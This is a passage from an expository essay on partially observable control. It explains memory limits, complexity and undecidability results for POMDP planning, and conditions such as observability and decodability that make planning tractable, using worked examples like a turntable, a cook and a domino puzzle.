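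This result is about how well an agent with a short memory can estimate its costs while someone else chooses its actions. It doesn't show how well the agent would do if it chose its own actions. Kim states a theorem about that too, but the proof contains a mistake. It subtracts the cost of one policy, replaces that cost with a larger one, and treats the result as an upper bound, even though subtracting a larger number gives a smaller result. The bound may still hold under suitable conditions, but this proof doesn't establish it.

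Filter stability also helps explain when Yu and Bertsekas's condition holds. According to *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025), if beliefs converge fast enough, the best average cost is the same from every starting belief. An agent in such a problem can then forget its past with little loss in performance.

### What too little memory must cost

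These results give upper limits on what an agent loses by forgetting. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) gives a lower limit, a loss that no controller with B bits of memory can avoid. The argument uses beliefs that require different actions, where each wrong action adds at least some fixed amount to the loss. The lower limit depends on that amount, on how often the agent has such beliefs, and on how often a controller with B bits of memory must confuse them. It holds even for controllers that use randomness and a clock.

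In one case the loss can be calculated exactly. Suppose a tray on a turntable has eight possible positions and at each step turns one position forward, one back, or not at all. The agent knows the tray's starting position. At each step after that, it sees the tray's position with probability 0.2, and otherwise sees only which way the tray turned. It earns 1 for each step at which it names the position correctly.

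With 3 bits the agent can remember the position and is always right. With 2 bits, the best it can do is to remember the position up to a half turn, so that it confuses each position with the one opposite. It can keep this record accurate, because a turn moves both candidates equally. Whenever it sees only the turn, it is right half the time. No other use of four memory values does better, since they can pick out at most four of eight equally likely positions. For K positions, if 2ᴮ divides K, the loss is

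[γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ)] × (1 − 2ᴮ/K),

where q is the probability of seeing the position. With a discount factor of 0.95 this comes to 7.6 out of a possible 20, all for the lack of one bit.

Kutay and colleagues also designed a method for choosing what a small memory should hold. It picks a few representative beliefs and, after each step, replaces the agent's belief with the nearest one. It tends to keep beliefs separate when they call for different actions. Among methods with the same amount of memory, from 4 to 16 states, it was best or tied for best on nine of eleven standard test problems. On the shuttle problem, it earned 32.94 with eight states, as much as a planner with the full belief, while a window that fit into the same memory earned nothing. On the hardest problem, it earned 0.60, compared with 2.08 for the full belief.

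Their main upper bound on the method's loss doesn't explain this success, because it requires the discount factor to be small enough to stop errors from building up as the agent updates its memory. At the setting they used in the experiments, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.01, so a reward one step away would count for almost nothing.

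## Can a finite agent find the policy it needs?

A very small machine may be able to carry out a policy that no one could find in a reasonable time. Similarly, someone who knows the combination of a bicycle lock can open it in seconds, but someone who doesn't may have to try ten thousand.

### Searching among mappings

The good regulator theorem limits the search for the best regulator to mappings from system events (S) to responses (R), which Conant and Ashby thought would make the search easier. With 20 system events and 10 possible responses, there are still 10²⁰ such mappings. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years to test them all.

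If the regulator sees the state and maximizes expected utility, its designer can choose the best response for each state separately. That takes only 200 evaluations, one for each response in each state.

Outcome entropy can't be minimized separately for each state, because the best response in one state depends on which outcomes the other states lead to. The designer can still easily find out whether the entropy can be zero by checking, for each outcome, whether every state has a response that leads to it. The problem becomes difficult when no outcome is available in every state.

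Suppose there are 30 equally likely states, and each outcome is available in only three of them. No outcome can have a probability above 1/10, so the entropy is at least log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A regulator can reach this minimum only if some ten outcomes cover all 30 states without overlapping. Finding ten such outcomes is a problem called exact cover by 3-sets, which is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The search that Conant and Ashby recommended can therefore be very hard even for a regulator that sees everything and acts only once.

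### A cook and an unknown guest

In a POMDP, planning can be hard even when the agent maximizes expected reward. Suppose a cook is preparing dinner for one guest, who could be anyone on a list of 100 people. There are 30 possible dishes, and the cook decides one at a time whether to make each of them. Each person on the list has three wishes, such as "fish, or cake, or no garlic", and is satisfied if the dinner meets at least one of them. The cook knows everyone's wishes but not who is coming. To be certain of satisfying the guest, she would have to find a combination of dishes that satisfies all 100 people.

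A cook deciding which of 30 dishes to serve has 2³⁰ possible menus, about a billion, and each further dish doubles the number. Deciding whether any menu satisfies everyone on her list is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Yet she needs no memory to carry out the best menu, because she can pin a list of 30 yes-or-no decisions to the wall and look up each dish as she comes to it.

Now suppose a coin toss decides every second dish, and the cook sees how each coin lands. To be certain of success, she needs a plan that satisfies everyone on the list however the coins fall. Finding such a plan is like finding a winning strategy against an opponent who makes every second move, and it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

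In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning in POMDPs with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The planning problem is to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected total reward. If the agent can see the state, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time.

They also proved that in some POMDPs, optimal policies have no description of polynomial size, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe differ are equal. In such a problem, a small machine couldn't run the optimal policy even if someone found it. Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reports that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or amount of the best, unless certain complexity classes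 collapse.

### The best controller of a given size

One could look only for small controllers. The peg board for the tiger problem has five memory states. With three actions and two observations, there are

3⁵ × 5¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 billion

ways to fill in the rules of a five-state controller that doesn't randomize, though many differ only in how they label the memory states. For ten memory states the number is 5.9 × 10²⁴. Evaluating any one of them is easy, but the cook's problem shows that finding the best one can be NP-hard even when one memory state is enough. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that methods which search a restricted class of policies at best reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves but that may be far from the best.

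A policy that needs many memory states can also have a short description, if it is a short program that computes with the agent's whole history. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of a policy with a short description is hard. This problem is complete for PP, a class of problems that amount to asking whether more than half of an exponentially long list of cases succeed. Finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, which roughly means guessing a policy and then solving a PP problem to check it. This is probably easier than a PSPACE-complete problem, but no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

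### Dominoes and policies

For tasks with no last step, it is undecidable whether any policy exceeds a given level of performance, meaning that no algorithm can answer this question correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* for total reward with or without discounting, long-run average reward, and the probability of avoiding bad states.

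They started from probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such a machine has finitely many states and reads a string of symbols. Each symbol moves it at random to a new state, and it accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) describes this as a POMDP without observations. The symbols are the agent's actions, and since the agent sees nothing, its policy is a fixed sequence of actions.

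The undecidability comes from a puzzle called Post's Correspondence Problem. Each domino has one string of digits on its top half and another on its bottom half, and the player can use as many copies of each domino as necessary:

| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The aim is to lay a row in which the top and bottom strings are the same. For these dominoes, the row A, C, B, C works because both strings are 101110011. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

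To turn the puzzle into a POMDP, we read each string as a binary fraction. The string 101110011 becomes 0.101110011 in binary, or about 0.725. A small automaton can accept with this probability by tossing a coin at each digit. On heads it stops, and accepts if the digit is 1, while on tails it goes on to the next digit. A 1 in the first place then adds ½ to the probability of acceptance, a 1 in the second place adds ¼, and so on, as in a binary fraction.

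Now let the agent's actions lay the dominoes. A hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the machine reads the top string, with fraction t, or the bottom string, with fraction b. If it reads the bottom string it reverses its answer, so it accepts with probability 1 − b. Overall, it accepts with probability

½t + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(t − b),

which is exactly ½ when the fractions are equal. A technical adjustment ensures that equal fractions mean equal strings. Finally, run two independent copies of the machine and count it as a success if the first accepts and the second rejects. The probability of success is then

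¼ − ¼(t − b)².

So a policy that succeeds with probability at least ¼ exists if and only if the dominoes have a solution. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a policy exists could also decide whether any given set of dominoes has a solution, and no algorithm can do that.

### Approximation with and without discounting

If the top and bottom strings first differ after fifty digits, the probability of success falls short of ¼ by less than 10⁻³⁰. Few designers would care about such a small difference, so it matters whether approximate answers are also impossible to compute.

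With discounted rewards, a computer can approximate the best total as precisely as we like by planning far enough ahead, because late rewards hardly matter, though this may take far too long in practice. If the best total differs from the threshold, a precise enough approximation will show which is larger. The discounted question is therefore undecidable only because of cases where the two are exactly equal.

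Without discounting, even rough approximation can be impossible. Fijalkow gives a short proof that no algorithm can always distinguish automata whose probability of acceptance can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 from those where it never exceeds ½. The proof magnifies small advantages. Suppose some string makes an automaton accept with probability 0.51. We build a larger machine that works in rounds, which the agent can't observe. In each round, a coin toss puts the machine on the left or the right, and the agent enters the string 100 times. If the machine is on the left and all 100 runs accept, the agent wins. If it is on the right and all 100 runs reject, the agent loses. Otherwise a new round begins.

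A win is (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55 times as likely as a loss, so the agent eventually wins with probability 0.98. Entering the string more often per round brings this closer to 1. If no string has a probability above ½, a win is never more likely than a loss. Approximating the agent's best chance of winning would therefore show whether such a string exists, which is undecidable. But the game lasts more than 10²⁹ rounds on average, and discounting would make such a distant reward almost worthless.

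The 1999 abstract applied the undecidability results to approximation in general. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), by the same three researchers, applies them to approximation only when the objective has no discounting.

For long-run average reward, a search can still succeed without anyone being able to confirm it. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that a computer can go through all finite controllers in order of size and calculate the average reward of each. One of them is nearly optimal, so the search will eventually reach it. But no algorithm can always tell when it has, because a larger controller might do much better.

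### When observations are informative

These results apply to the worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be easier. The tiger problem is a POMDP too, and researchers solved it decades ago. Golowich and colleagues noticed that in the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's hardness proofs, the agent receives no observations about the hidden state, like the cook who learns nothing about her guest. They asked whether planning becomes easier if every observation is somewhat informative.

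Their condition is called observability. It requires that, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖P(o|b) − P(o|b′)‖ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖,

where P(o|b) lists the probabilities of the next observation under belief b, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences. Here γ measures how informative the observations are and isn't a discount factor. In the guessing game, where each observation matches the hidden bit with probability 0.8, beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 that the bit is 1 differ by 0.8 in total. The probabilities of observing a 1 are 0.74 and 0.5, so the observation probabilities differ by 0.48. The ratio is 0.6, and it is the same for any other pair of beliefs, so γ = 0.6.

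Golowich and colleagues proved that under this condition old information loses its importance, whatever the transition probabilities are. If an agent forgets its belief and starts again from a uniform one, then after t steps its belief differs from the correct one by at most

(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × the number of states

on average. In the guessing game, 39 observations are enough to bring this below 0.01. An algorithm can therefore plan over windows of recent actions and observations instead of whole histories. The time it needs is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For n = 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

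That is a large improvement, but 10³⁰ steps are still too many for any computer. The exponent in the guarantee is also proportional to 1/γ⁴, which is 10,000 when γ is 0.1. Golowich and colleagues showed that even observable POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm if satisfiability problems like the cook's take exponential time.

Observability also requires more than being able to tell individual states apart. Suppose a robot is in one of four rooms arranged in a square, and its sensor reports at random either whether the room is in the north or south, or whether it is in the east or west. Any two rooms give clearly different report probabilities. But if the robot is equally likely to be in either of two diagonally opposite rooms, the report probabilities are the same for both diagonals, so γ = 0.

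*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that covers this robot. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if someone can guess the state correctly from the latest observation alone with probability at least ρ, whichever state it is. Each of the robot's reports leaves two possible rooms, so tossing a coin between them gives ρ = ½. A designer can calculate the best ρ in polynomial time, but finding the best γ is NP-hard.

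Their algorithm relies on long runs of wrong guesses being unlikely. If each guess is right with probability ½, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is less than one in a thousand. An agent that knew when the last correct guess occurred could ignore everything before it. The agent doesn't know this, but for each of the last few steps it can keep a probability that the last correct guess occurred then. These probabilities take far less space than a fine grid of beliefs about many states. Planning takes quasipolynomial time here too, for any fixed ρ. The cook gains little from this, because the exponent is proportional to 1/ρ and no way of guessing can identify each of 100 possible guests with a probability above 1/100.

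### When the rules are unknown

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the rules of its world. If it doesn't know them, we can treat them as part of the hidden state, like the uncertain accuracy of the agent's hearing in the tiger problem. Suppose the robot in the corridor sees which square it is in but doesn't know whether the floor is dry or wet. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one. The state now includes the floor's condition as well as the robot's square, so there are eight states instead of four.

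To choose its move, this robot needs to know its square and the probability that the floor is dry, whereas a robot that knew the floor's condition would need only its square. Each successful move multiplies the odds of a dry floor by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The robot now has infinitely many possible situations instead of four, although it still sees exactly where it is.

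Planning remains manageable in this example because the robot tracks only one number besides its square. If each of the four squares may be wet or dry, there are 16 possible floors and 64 hidden states. Four probabilities are enough if the squares' conditions are independent, but otherwise the robot may need 15. If the chance of a successful move could be any number between 0 and 1, there would be infinitely many hidden states, and results about finite POMDPs would no longer apply directly.

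This approach needs no separate theory of exploration. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. The robot's next step may both bring it closer to the goal and test the floor.

But the results on informative observations help less here. The robot sees the same square whether the floor is wet or dry, and learns about the floor only by comparing successive squares, so γ = 0. The value of ρ falls from ½ with two possible floors to 1/16 with 16. Golowich and colleagues suggest looking for versions of their condition that cover several steps. They also note that learning in an unknown environment includes the difficulty of planning, and that theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming an oracle does the planning.

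### Should design begin with a model?

Conant and Ashby's advice to a designer who wondered how to start was "A model will be needed; let's build one." In most of the hardness results above, the designer already has a perfect model. The cook knows everyone's wishes, and the person with the dominoes can see every digit. Most of the work of finding a policy may therefore remain after the model is built.

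A designer also doesn't always have to start with a model. The cook could try out menus on real guests, and an engineer can adjust a PID controller by watching the temperature. A model lets the designer test policies without suffering the consequences of bad ones, which is a very good reason to build one for an airport. That reason rests on cost and safety, and the 1970 theorem does not strengthen it.

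Starting with the sensors may be more useful. Golowich and colleagues observe that designers often can't change how a system behaves but can install more or better sensors. Dobson and colleagues give the example of a parent who can't control how a baby becomes hungry but can measure how much milk it drinks. The cook would only need to ask who is coming to dinner.
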